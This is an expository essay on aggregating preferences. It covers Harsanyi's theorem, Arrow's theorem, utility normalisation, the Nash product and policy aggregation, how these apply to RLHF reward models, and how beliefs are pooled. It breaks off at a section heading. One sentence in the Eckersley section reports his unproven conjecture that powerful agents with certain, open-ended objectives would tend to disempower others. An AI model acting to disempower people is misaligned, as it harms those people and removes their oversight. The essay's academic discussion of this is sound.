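The economist Amartya Sen objected that in Harsanyi's version the weights could depend on the utilities. The theorem takes one set of preferences as given, so a group could weight Ana and Ben equally now but count Ben five times as heavily if his tastes were different, without violating any of the premises. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, ruled this out by applying the premises to a rule that covers every possible set of VNM utilities. He also required the group's ranking of two lotteries to depend only on people's utilities for those two. The same weights must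 then apply whatever people's utilities are, and if swapping people's names makes no difference, the weights are equal.

Harsanyi had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in 1953. In this argument, an observer ranks outcomes for Ana and Ben while having an equal chance of becoming either of them, tastes included. If the observer satisfies the VNM axioms and would adopt the ranking of whichever person they became, they rank outcomes by average utility. For a fixed number of people, this gives the same ranking as the sum. A offers a half chance of 1 and a half chance of 0, so it is worth 0.5 and ranks above C, which is worth 0.4. The equal chances give Ana and Ben equal weight, but the observer must still be able to compare a gain to Ana with a gain to Ben. The philosopher John Rawls later made a similar device famous as the veil of ignorance. He denied that people behind the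 veil should use probabilities, and argued that they would choose the outcome whose worst-off position is best, which here is C.

### Fair chances and equal outcomes

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) attacked the premise that the group's preferences must satisfy independence. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, Ana and Ben, who want it. It can give the good to Ana (outcome A), give it to Ben (outcome B), or toss a coin to decide between them. If the government is indifferent between A and B, independence requires it to be indifferent between A and the coin toss. Many people would say the coin toss is better than A because it gives Ben a fair chance.

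*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) shows how a group that agrees with Diamond could rank lotteries. It keeps strong Pareto and continuity, but replaces the group's independence axiom with two conditions that apply when the group is indifferent between lotteries X and Y. The first is symmetry, which means that a one-third chance of X and a two-thirds chance of Y is as good as the reverse, and likewise for other probabilities. The second is that if one member prefers X and another prefers Y, a fair coin between them is strictly better than either. The group's utility must then be a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities that rises with each of them and is curved to favour mixing. An example is u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂, which gives 1 for A, 1 for B, 1.25 for the coin between them and 0.96 for C. This group agrees with Ana and Ben that the coin beats C, and also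 ranks the coin above giving Ana the good.

If the coin lands heads, however, the group is back at outcome A and, by its own ranking, prefers to toss again. To stop, it has to count the chance that Ben had before the toss and has now lost. The same dispute over whether the past is relevant arose when Dana's choices broke independence. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but reject his conclusion.

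One could save independence by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "Ana gets the good after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the good by decree" count as different outcomes. But if neither Ana nor Ben cares how the decision was made, Pareto indifference still requires the group to be indifferent between those two outcomes.

People who value equality for its own sake object instead to the Pareto condition. Compare the coin between A and B with a coin that gives both people 1 or both people 0. Each person expects 0.5 either way, so the group must be indifferent, although the first coin always produces a winner and a loser and the second never does. An egalitarian may therefore want to apply Pareto conditions only to outcomes that are certain. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that this is a principled reason for rejecting them for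 lotteries. But a group that rejects them must be willing to overrule everyone, as it does when it maximizes the expected minimum and picks C. There is also less reason to defer to unanimity when people agree on a lottery only because they disagree about the probabilities. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that everyone has the same probabilities.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

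Harsanyi presented the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Sen and Weymark (1991) denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism, arguing that VNM utilities represent choices between lotteries and that nobody had shown they measure how well off a person is.

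Suppose each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being, because people are cautious about risking it. Compare giving two people 5 units of well-being each with giving one of them 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of the VNM utilities is 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's group prefers the equal split. Its preference fits prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the theorem still implies that a group respecting its members' caution about risking their own well-being must be correspondingly averse to inequality in well-being.

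Harsanyi argued, by analogy with results like Savage's, that a person who makes rational and impartial moral choices must act as if they compared people's utilities, just as a rational person must act as if they assigned probabilities to events. This explains how sums of utilities can guide moral choices, but it doesn't show that the quantities being summed are amounts of well-being. D'Aspremont and Mongin offer partial support. They show that, when the group's ranking depends only on its members' utilities, the independence axiom is equivalent to allowing comparisons of utility gains between people while ignoring absolute utility levels. Utilitarians need exactly that kind of comparison, though D'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge the objection that it isn't sufficient for utilitarianism.

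The philosopher John Broome begins his answer by suggesting that one life may be better than another without there being a fact about how much better. If so, we can define quantities of well-being so that a prospect is better for a person exactly when it offers more expected well-being. VNM utility then measures well-being by definition. If well-being already came in quantities, the same principle would be hard to believe, because it would imply that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is always as good as keeping what one has.

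Greaves builds on this point, arguing that when the early utilitarians wrote about well-being, their words did not settle which measure they meant. She compares well-being to the size of boxes in a warehouse. Everyone can see which box fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Well-being also has rival measures. Suppose someone considers two years with a painful condition as good as one year in full health, but would accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death for a cure. Life with the condition is then worth half of life in full health if measured by the trade-off in time, but 0.8 if measured by the gamble. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi chose one permissible meaning, and Sen and Weymark's objection is about semantics. But anyone who uses the theorem still has to choose a measure, and the example shows that this choice can change the numbers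 a great deal.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) tried to answer Sen without redefining anything. They assume an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the classical sum of well-being. If this observer also satisfies Harsanyi's premises, they must rank the same outcomes by a weighted sum of VNM utilities. The two rankings can't always agree if utility is the square root of well-being, because the sum of well-being is the same for 5 and 5 as for 10 and 0, but the sum of the square roots is not. If the outcomes are varied enough, the rankings agree everywhere only if the weighted utilities rise linearly with well-being. This reply works for someone who is already a utilitarian about riskless outcomes. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that it meets Sen's critique but does not provide a foundation for utilitarianism.

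### Weaker premises

Real people often violate the VNM axioms, and a group may have good reasons not to satisfy them. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, shows how much of Harsanyi's conclusion survives without assuming any of the expected utility axioms. The paper assumes that the group cares only about the prospects each person faces, that it ranks lotteries as an individual would when those lotteries treat everyone identically, and that it is impartial between people. Under these conditions, the group must rank lotteries exactly as an individual would who had an equal chance of being each of its members.

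This is the impartial observer's question again, but the answer no longer has to be an average. If the numbers in A, B and C are levels of well-being, then A and the coin between A and B both offer a half chance of level 1 and a half chance of level 0, while C offers 0.4 for certain. The group ranks C against the coin as an individual would rank 0.4 for certain against that gamble, and if the two are incomparable for individuals, they are incomparable for the group. A and the coin rank equally, so anyone persuaded by Diamond's example will find this result no more satisfactory than Harsanyi's.

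Another weakening keeps the VNM axioms but lets the Pareto condition fail by a limited amount. This matters in practice because no built or trained system will respect unanimity perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) considers a group that may rank X below Y even when every member ranks X at least as high as Y, as long as the group's utility for X is at most ε lower than for Y. A single weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights and an added constant, is then within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. Conversely, any group utility function that close to such a sum violates the Pareto condition by at most ε.

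In one of Nascimento's examples, one person's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and 0, the other's are 0, 1 and 1, and the group's are 0, 0.8 and 1. Both people are indifferent between the last two outcomes, but the group's utilities for them differ by 0.2, which is the size of the violation. A weighted sum with a weight of 0 on the first person, 0.8 on the second and a constant of 0.1 gives 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, each 0.1 away from the group's utility.

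The bound is useful only when ε is small compared with the range of the group's utilities. For example, the expected minimum assigns utilities of 0, 0 and 0.4 to outcomes A, B and C. It ranks C above the coin by 0.4, although both people prefer the coin, so the violation is as large as the whole range. The closest weighted sum without negative weights gives Ana and Ben zero weight and assigns 0.2 to every outcome. Nascimento also finds that an approximate version of strong Pareto doesn't guarantee positive weights, so a near-utilitarian system could still give someone zero weight unless it meets a stricter condition. The result doesn't apply to systems that violate independence.

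### From extrapolated volition to reward models

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a powerful AI system would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such a system would have to combine the wants of billions of people. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argued from the theorem that the system should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, since any alternative could lead it to make a choice that is worse for everyone. A commenter replied that the post oversold its case, because someone who dislikes the theorem's conclusion can reject one of its premises.

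The commenter had a point. The expected minimum does make choices that are worse for everyone, but the minimum of expectations and the quadratic rule never do. They violate independence instead. In any single choice where the system can also randomise between the options, an option maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities if no alternative, including a random mix, is better for everyone. If the group's ranking also satisfies the VNM axioms, the weights must stay the same from one choice to the next. The case for a fixed weighted sum is therefore only as strong as the case for holding an AI system to those axioms, and the money-pump arguments supported completeness less than transitivity.

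Hänni's list of possible applications of the theorem includes a family, a country, the European Union and an AI agent acting for a collection of humans. He warns that it isn't obvious how or whether the theorem applies to several of these, and suggests that some groups might reasonably have preferences that they don't hold on behalf of any member.

The theorem also applies to RLHF, although Halpern and colleagues, among others, have more often approached disagreement through voting theory. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, and RLHF, leaving aside the KL penalty, ranks policies by their expected score. A single reward model therefore gives the whole group of annotators one VNM ranking. If that ranking is to respect Pareto indifference, the score must be a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities plus a constant. A developer who wants to protect minorities might prefer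 to maximise the lowest expected utility among several groups of annotators. That rule violates independence, so no single score per response can reproduce its ranking of policies.

The standard training procedure doesn't guarantee that the fitted score is a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities. Let A, B and C be three responses to a prompt, and suppose half the annotators have Ana's utilities, half have Ben's, and none makes mistakes. Those like Ana choose A over C and C over B, and those like Ben choose the reverse. The annotators split 50 to 50 on every pair, so the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score. A policy that always answers C therefore gets the same expected score as one that answers A or B at random, although every annotator prefers the random one.

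Now suppose C were worth 0.9 to each person instead of 0.4. Every annotator would make the same choices as before, and the reward model would be the same, but everyone would now prefer the policy that always answers C. Error-free comparisons show which response each annotator prefers and leave out how strongly, and a weighted sum cannot be calculated without that. (Annotators who do make mistakes reveal a little more, if they make fewer of them when the difference is large.)

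## Where do the common scale and the weights come from?

Ana's utilities for the train, the coach and staying at home were 10, 6 and 0, and Ben's were 4, 7 and 5. The train had the higher total, 14 to 13, assuming both sets of numbers were on the same scale. If we double Ben's utilities to 8, 14 and 10, they describe the same preferences, but the coach now has the higher total, 20 to 18. If we multiply Ben's utilities by k, the train wins when k is below 4/3 and the coach wins when k is above it. Adding a constant to his utilities doesn't change the ranking, because it changes every option's total by the same amount.

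Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine k, which is in effect Ben's weight. AI systems that learn from behaviour face the same problem. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that an observer can recover a reward function that explains someone's optimal behaviour, but can't distinguish it from the same function doubled.

The missing information has to come from a comparison between people. The economist Kenneth Arrow described one possible source, extended sympathy, which is the judgment that it is better to be me in this situation than to be you in that one. Nobody faces such a choice, so the evidence is a thought experiment, and two careful people may reach different answers. In their survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) call choosing comparable utilities "a momentous and thorny task" and say that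 the formal theory offers no clue about how to do it.

### Arrow's theorem

A group could try to avoid the problem by using only people's rankings. In the early 1950s Arrow proved that this leaves very little room. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete group ranking, and asked for four properties. Two are transitivity and the Pareto condition, and the others are:

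- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

No rule has all four. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that only have to pick a winner.

The proof is short for two people. Suppose Ana prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and the group sides with Ana. Suppose both also rank a third option, z, just above x. By Pareto, the group prefers z to x, and it already prefers x to y, so it prefers z to y. Ana prefers z to y and Ben prefers y to z, so the group has sided with Ana again. By independence, it sides with her whenever they disagree this way about z and y, whatever either of them thinks of x. Placing z just below y instead shows that the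 group also sides with Ana when she prefers x to z and Ben prefers z to x. Repeating these steps shows that the group sides with her on every pair of options, which makes her a dictator.

The group could avoid this only by treating every conflict as a tie, but that rule can contradict a preference everyone shares. Suppose Ana ranks x first, z second and y third, while Ben ranks y first, x second and z third. They disagree about x and y, and about y and z, so the group is indifferent within each pair. By transitivity it must also be indifferent between x and z, although both Ana and Ben prefer x to z. With more people, a similar argument starts with a set of people who together win every conflict and shrinks it until one person is left.

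### What comparisons between people make possible

In 1970, Amartya Sen let the group's rule use utilities and asked which changes of scale should leave the group's ranking unchanged. If each person's scale is arbitrary, using utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's conclusion. Independence lets the group use only each person's utilities for the two options being compared, and a positive affine transformation can turn two different numbers into any other two in the same order. Ana's 10 and 6 could equally be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0, so the group can use only which number is larger.

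More rules become available as the group becomes able to compare people:

| What the group can compare between people | Changes of scale that must not affect its ranking | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's own factor and own constant | A dictator's ranking |
| Gains and losses | A shared factor, but each person's own constant | Weighted sums |
| Levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Ranking by the lowest utility |
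| Gains, losses and levels | A shared factor and a shared constant | Sums, the lowest utility, and sums that give more weight to whoever is worse off |

The second row gives another route to the weighted sum, without lotteries. If the group must also treat people alike, the weights are equal. A proof that d'Aspremont and Gevers credit to John Milnor shows why. Suppose two options give Ana and Ben utilities of (5, 1) and (2, 4), which have the same total. Equal treatment lets us swap the names in the first, giving (1, 5). Each person's zero point is arbitrary, so we can subtract 1 from Ana's utility and 4 from Ben's in both options, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). Swapping the names in one of these makes the two identical, so the group must be indifferent between the original options. By Pareto, any option with a higher total is then better.

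The minimum rule is not available in that row, because adding a constant to one person's utilities can change who counts as worst off.

### Does Arrow's theorem limit RLHF?

Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that no voting rule can be used to train an AI system through RLHF while respecting democratic norms, because a rule with Arrow's other properties must give all the authority to one annotator. In one example, 30 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z, 45 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and 25 per cent rank them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y by 55 to 45, Y to Z by 75 to 25, and Z to X by 70 to 30. A reward model gives each response one number, so it cannot reproduce this cycle.

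But it does not have to obey a dictator either. The Borda count gives a response two points for each first place and one for each second place. With 100 annotators, Y gets 120 points, Z gets 95 and X gets 85. This ranking is transitive, respects unanimity and counts everyone equally. But the Borda count violates independence, because X would beat Y by 55 to 45 if Z were not on the list. Standard RLHF behaves much like the Borda count. It also avoids Arrow's conclusion by giving up independence, so the choice of responses to compare can affect which one ranks first. Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rule still makes sense, since different rules can give different results from the same annotators.

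Another option is to randomise. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a result that the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic method that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions. In Mishra's example, it chooses X with probability 0.5, Y with 0.4 and Z with 0.1, and no response beats that mixture by majority on average.

Cardinal data, such as numerical ratings, give the group more than rankings, but Sen's framework shows that this isn't enough to avoid Arrow's result. A developer must also assume comparable units or give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, say that Harsanyi avoided the result by assuming expected-utility preferences and dropping independence. They propose aggregating choice probabilities, so that if everyone would choose A more often than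 B, the group must too. This requires no comparison of how intensely people care.

RLHF can also introduce a comparison between people's utilities without anyone deciding to make one. Suppose two annotators have the same utility gap of 1 between two answers, but the first has a choice precision β of 3 and the second has a β of 1. The first picks the better answer 95 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent. A developer who fits a separate model to each while assuming β = 1 will estimate gaps of 3 and 1. Adding those scores gives the first annotator three times the weight of the second.

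Mishra also uses Sen's theorem on individual rights, which shows that the Pareto principle can conflict with letting at least two people each decide a private matter. In Sen's example, Prude would most like nobody to read a certain novel, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each controls his own reading, Lewd reads the novel and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer the reverse. Mishra's version, about three statements on a political party, doesn't produce this conflict, because the statement that wins under the rights he assigns is one annotator's favourite. The theorem is sound, but it matters most for a system that must give everyone the same output. A system that answers users separately can let each of them decide many private matters.

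### Building a common scale from each person's utilities

If no outside comparison is available, a developer can standardise each person's utilities and add the results. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Adding utilities on this scale is called relative utilitarianism. Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the options, so everyone's utilities have the same spread.

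The two methods can disagree. Suppose Ella and Finn have these utilities for four options:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Finn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum, range normalised | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sum, divided by standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0 |

Ella's and Finn's utilities both already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing and b still wins. Ella's standard deviation is 0.426, because only one option stands out for her, and Finn's is 0.5. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives Ella's preference for a more weight, and a wins.

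Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave relative utilitarianism an axiomatic justification. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's version, the group's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and don't change if anyone's utility is rescaled or if people swap preferences. The group also satisfies strong Pareto and an extension of it to subgroups, which says that if the rankings based on one part of the population and on the rest both favour x over y, the whole group favours x. Finally, removing redundant options doesn't change the group's ranking of those that remain. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone. With at least four outcomes, three people and enough variety in their preferences, the only rule that satisfies all these axioms adds range-normalised utilities.

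The redundancy axiom explains why the ends of the scale are special. For one person, any outcome between their best and worst is as good as some gamble between those two, so it adds nothing to what the extremes already provide. Variance normalisation violates this axiom. If we list option a twice in the example, perhaps because a second response says the same thing in other words, Ella's standard deviation rises to 0.482 and Finn's falls to 0.490. The totals become 2.07 for a and 2.14 for b, so duplicating a makes it lose. This is a serious defect for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

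Arrow pointed out that, under range normalisation, adding an option that everyone ranks last can change which option comes first. Suppose we add an option e that both Ella and Finn rank last, with a utility of −0.1 for Ella and −1 for Finn. Finn's range doubles while Ella's barely grows, so the differences between his other options shrink on the common scale, and a now beats b by 1.50 to 1.14. A fixed list of outcomes that includes the worst imaginable case for each person would prevent such reversals, but then the developer's description of the worst case would determine the weights.

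### Multiplying gains and comparing policies

The Nash product multiplies people's gains over a fallback, the outcome if they fail to agree. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same and people's utilities don't need a common unit. If Ella and Finn's fallback is d, options a and c score 0 and b scores 0.05, so b ranks first.

If Ella and Finn can randomise, the product of their expected utilities is highest when they choose a with probability 0.47 and b with probability 0.53, which gives Ella 0.50 and Finn 0.53. The product ranks this lottery above both a and b, which no VNM ranking can do. The rule therefore satisfies Pareto but violates the group's independence axiom, like the other alternatives to the weighted sum. Its choice also depends on the fallback. If failing to agree would leave Finn with 0.5 instead of 0, the best lottery gives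 b a probability of 0.78. For a chatbot, the fallback might be a refusal or the base model's answer, and people would disagree about which is appropriate.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing reward scales by scoring a policy on where each person ranks it among all possible policies. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the points for all policies fill a many-sided solid. If Ella prefers a policy to 70 per cent of this solid by volume, it scores 0.7 for her, however we scale her rewards. The group can then maximise the lowest score, which Alamdari and colleagues call the max-quantile rule, or maximise the sum of the scores, which is a version of the Borda count.

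Some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The policy at the solid's centre of mass does so. Each person's reward is constant on parallel flat slices through the solid, and a theorem of Branko Grünbaum shows that a slice through the centre of mass, in any direction, leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The guarantee cannot be improved in general, but individual cases can be much better. For Ella and Finn, the max-quantile policy chooses b about two-thirds of the time and a the rest, and each of them prefers it to about 74 per cent of all policies.

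The team tested the rules on a simulated inspector who could check one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of ten people cared about a random subset of the warehouses and had penalties of a random scale. In the results below, each person's outcome is on a scale from their worst possible outcome to their best. A lower Gini index means less inequality.

| Rule | Gini index | Geometric mean of outcomes |
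|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Lowest reward | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda by volume | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum almost ignored one person, which is good evidence against adding rewards with arbitrary scales. But Alamdari and colleagues did not include the most obvious competitor, the sum of range-normalised rewards. Their method also depends on how the developer describes the actions. Suppose the only actions are a, which is all Ella wants, and b, which is all Finn wants. The max-quantile policy gives each action half the time. If we add a duplicate of a, policies that suit Ella fill more of the solid, and b's share falls to 29 per cent. When several policies are tied, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest summed rewards, which again depends on the arbitrary scales.

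### Asking people which compromise is best

These axioms and examples don't show which rule people would accept. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to choose between three public health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In their example, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another would cut it by $51 for all three. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the equal one has the larger Nash product (132,651 against 10,201). Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times or years of life.

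The two rules disagreed in 18 of the main scenarios, and those 18 produced 216 answers in each of four conditions. Participants saw a bar chart whose areas corresponded to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes corresponded to the product, both charts, or neither.

| Charts shown | Chose the Nash option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
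| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

People favoured the Nash option even when the chart displayed the sum. The result without charts deserves less confidence, because when both rules recommended the same option, only 42 per cent of the participants who saw no charts picked it. Moore and colleagues also found that people preferred the Nash product to the minimum rule and to a sum with a penalty for inequality.

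But the experiment treats dollars, days and years as if they were utilities, so it doesn't show that people reject adding utilities. If utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, each doubling of the amount adds the same utility, and adding utilities ranks options the same way as multiplying the amounts. Participants who chose the equal proposal may have valued equality, or they may have thought that the first $51 matters more than the next $50.

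The same ambiguity affects attempts to learn a social welfare function from data. Mishra cites work that modelled people's combined moral preferences using answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars with millions of participants. A simpler approach is to fit a family of rules that Moore and colleagues describe. In the standard form, each rule maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α), where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum, as α approaches 1 it ranks options like the Nash product, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum rule. Choosing the equal proposal in the example implies an α above about 0.47, and further choices would narrow the range. But the estimate takes each person's u as given, so it can tell a developer how much inequality people tolerate only on an assumed scale, which has to come from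 another source.

### Should a powerful system have a single utility function?

Even a perfect common scale would not settle every question about whom to benefit, because some decisions affect how many people will exist. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) uses theorems about such decisions to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. The theorems are by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, and the simplest involves four plausible principles.

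If a million people have a very high level of welfare, say 100, then raising them to 101 and adding a vast number of people at level 1 does not make things worse, since everyone has a life worth living and nobody loses. Levelling everyone to 2 is at least as good, if the added population is large enough, because it removes a great inequality at the expense of relatively few people. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better still. But it also seems that some population with excellent lives, such as the original million, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, as they are at level 3. These four judgments form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy them all. Maximising total welfare, for instance, violates the last one by ranking a large enough population with lives barely worth living above the original million, which philosophers call the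 Repugnant Conclusion.

Eckersley proposes that the system should be uncertain instead. It could leave some pairs of populations unranked, but it would then have to give up at least two of the four judgments, because if it gave up only one, the other three would imply the opposite of that judgment by transitivity. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four judgments, so the probabilities of violating each judgment add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n judgments, the bound is 1/n.

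These theorems show that a complete ranking has to violate a strong intuition. They don't show that using a complete ranking is a mistake, and some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley replies, partly on political grounds, that building one answer into a powerful system would be irresponsible when people agree so little about which principle to give up. He adds that learning the objective from people doesn't help if the output is still a complete ranking, because their judgments contain the same conflict.

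An uncertain system still has to act, and Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision, search for a clearly better option or choose at random among the options likely enough to be best. He admits that none of these is ideal. If the system instead gave each moral theory a utility function and maximised the probability-weighted sum, it would have a single utility function again. It would also need a common scale for the theories, which raises the problem of Ana and Ben's units again.

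The argument is weaker for systems that serve a fixed group of people, because this cycle depends on adding new people. Eckersley replies that similar theorems probably hold for conflicts between goals such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and that even a tool for allocating medical resources can affect who is born. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives will do so only to agents that threaten a wide range of objectives.

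## What if the people served hold different beliefs?

The options in Harsanyi's theorem are lotteries with stated probabilities, so Ana and Ben can disagree about how good an outcome is but not about how likely it is, whereas people often disagree about both.

Suppose Ana and Ben could spend tomorrow at the coast. If it is sunny, Ana gains 20 units of utility and Ben, who burns easily, loses 25. If it rains, they will visit museums, and Ben gains 20 while Ana loses 25. Staying at home is worth 0 to each. Ana puts the chance of sun at 60 per cent and Ben puts it at 40 per cent, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2 from the trip and wants to go. But their utilities add up to −5 whatever the weather. A group that adds their utilities with equal weights will therefore stay at home whatever it believes about the weather, which violates the Pareto condition.

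Giving one of them most of the weight would solve the problem for this trip, but Mongin proved in 1995 that it would not work for every choice of this kind.

### Why beliefs and tastes can't both be combined

Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* restates the 1995 theorem for two people in Savage's framework, where everyone has their own probabilities and utilities. Suppose that Ana and Ben both satisfy Savage's axioms and that their tastes are neither the same nor exactly opposed. Then a group ranking can satisfy both Savage's axioms and strong Pareto only if Ana and Ben have identical probabilities.

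The proof starts as Harsanyi's did. Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, except that each member's expectation now uses that member's own probabilities. Consider a change that affects only what happens if it is sunny. With weights a_Ana and a_Ben, it raises the group's expected utility by

a_Ana × P_Ana(sun) × (Ana's gain) + a_Ben × P_Ben(sun) × (Ben's gain)

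If the weights are equal, the group must count Ana's gains against Ben's in the ratio 60 to 40 on a sunny day and 40 to 60 on a rainy day. But Savage's axioms give the group a single utility function over outcomes that applies in any weather, so the two ratios must be equal. This requires P_Ana/P_Ben to be the same for sun as for rain. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so that ratio must be 1. Setting one weight to zero would also remove the conflict, but it would make the other person a dictator, which violates strong Pareto.

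If Ana and Ben share their probabilities, the argument leads back to Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they share their tastes, the group can use a weighted average of their probabilities, a method known as linear pooling. The impossibility arises when they differ in both. (With more than two people, a few other combinations are possible.)

The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had reached a similar conclusion in 1979, using an approach closer to Arrow's. They considered procedures that derive a group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its utilities only from its members' utilities, and that keep any probabilities all members share. Only dictatorial procedures of this kind satisfy the Pareto condition.

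Mongin and Pivato report several proofs that the impossibility holds even without the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of the independence axiom. It needs only statewise dominance, which requires the group to prefer an option that it ranks higher in every possible state of the world. The trip is an example, since the group does better at home in either weather. The group's utilities could instead depend on the state, but Mongin and Pivato object that Savage's method then no longer picks out a unique set of probabilities, so nobody can say what the group believes.

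### Spurious unanimity

Mongin argued in 1997 that the fault lies in the Pareto condition. Ana wants to go to the coast because she expects sun, and Ben wants to go because he expects rain. They agree on the trip only because they disagree about both what the weather will be and which weather would be good for it. Mongin called this spurious unanimity. A reliable forecast would end their agreement, because one of them would then want to stay at home. A group has good reason to defer to its members' tastes, because tastes can't be mistaken, but it has less reason to defer to their probability judgments.

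In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a weaker Pareto condition. It applies only to options whose outcomes depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. A bet on a coin that Ana and Ben both think is fair qualifies, but the trip doesn't, so the group is free to stay at home. If everyone satisfies Savage's axioms, this condition implies that the group's utility for outcomes is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could count everyone's tastes equally and still give more weight to the beliefs of whoever knows most about the weather.

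Mongin and Pivato show that this repair doesn't rule out all spurious agreement. Suppose a parcel is at one of three depots, and Ana and Ben both start with probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent for depots 1, 2 and 3. Ana then learns that it isn't at depot 3, and Ben learns that it isn't at depot 1, but neither tells the other. Ana is now 96 per cent sure that it is at depot 1, and Ben is equally sure that it is at depot 3. They can send a courier either to depots 1 and 3 or to depot 2. Both prefer the first plan and give it a 96 per cent chance of success, so the weaker Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. But their two pieces of news together imply that the parcel is at depot 2. Averaging their probabilities doesn't help, since the average gives depot 2 only 4 per cent.

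A group could instead ignore its members' preferences between uncertain options and defer to them only about final outcomes. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse objected that what counts as final depends on the description. "A sunny day at the coast" can be treated as an outcome, but it becomes a gamble once someone asks whether the last train home will run. They constructed a case in which a group that keeps refining its descriptions keeps reversing its choice between two options.

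In a 2014 paper that Mongin and Pivato cite, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson propose a different test. A unanimous preference counts only if everyone would still have it under some single set of probabilities. Ana wants the trip only if the chance of sun is above 56 per cent, and Ben only if it is below 44 per cent, so the trip fails. If the losses were 10 instead of 25, as in Mongin and Pivato's own example, the trip would pass, because at 50 per cent each of them would expect a gain of 5. That seems right, since their total utility would then be positive in any weather, even though they would still hope for different weather. But the test doesn't catch the mistake about the parcel, because a shared belief that it is probably at depot 1 or 3 would support the courier's wasted journey.

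### A bet over a cake

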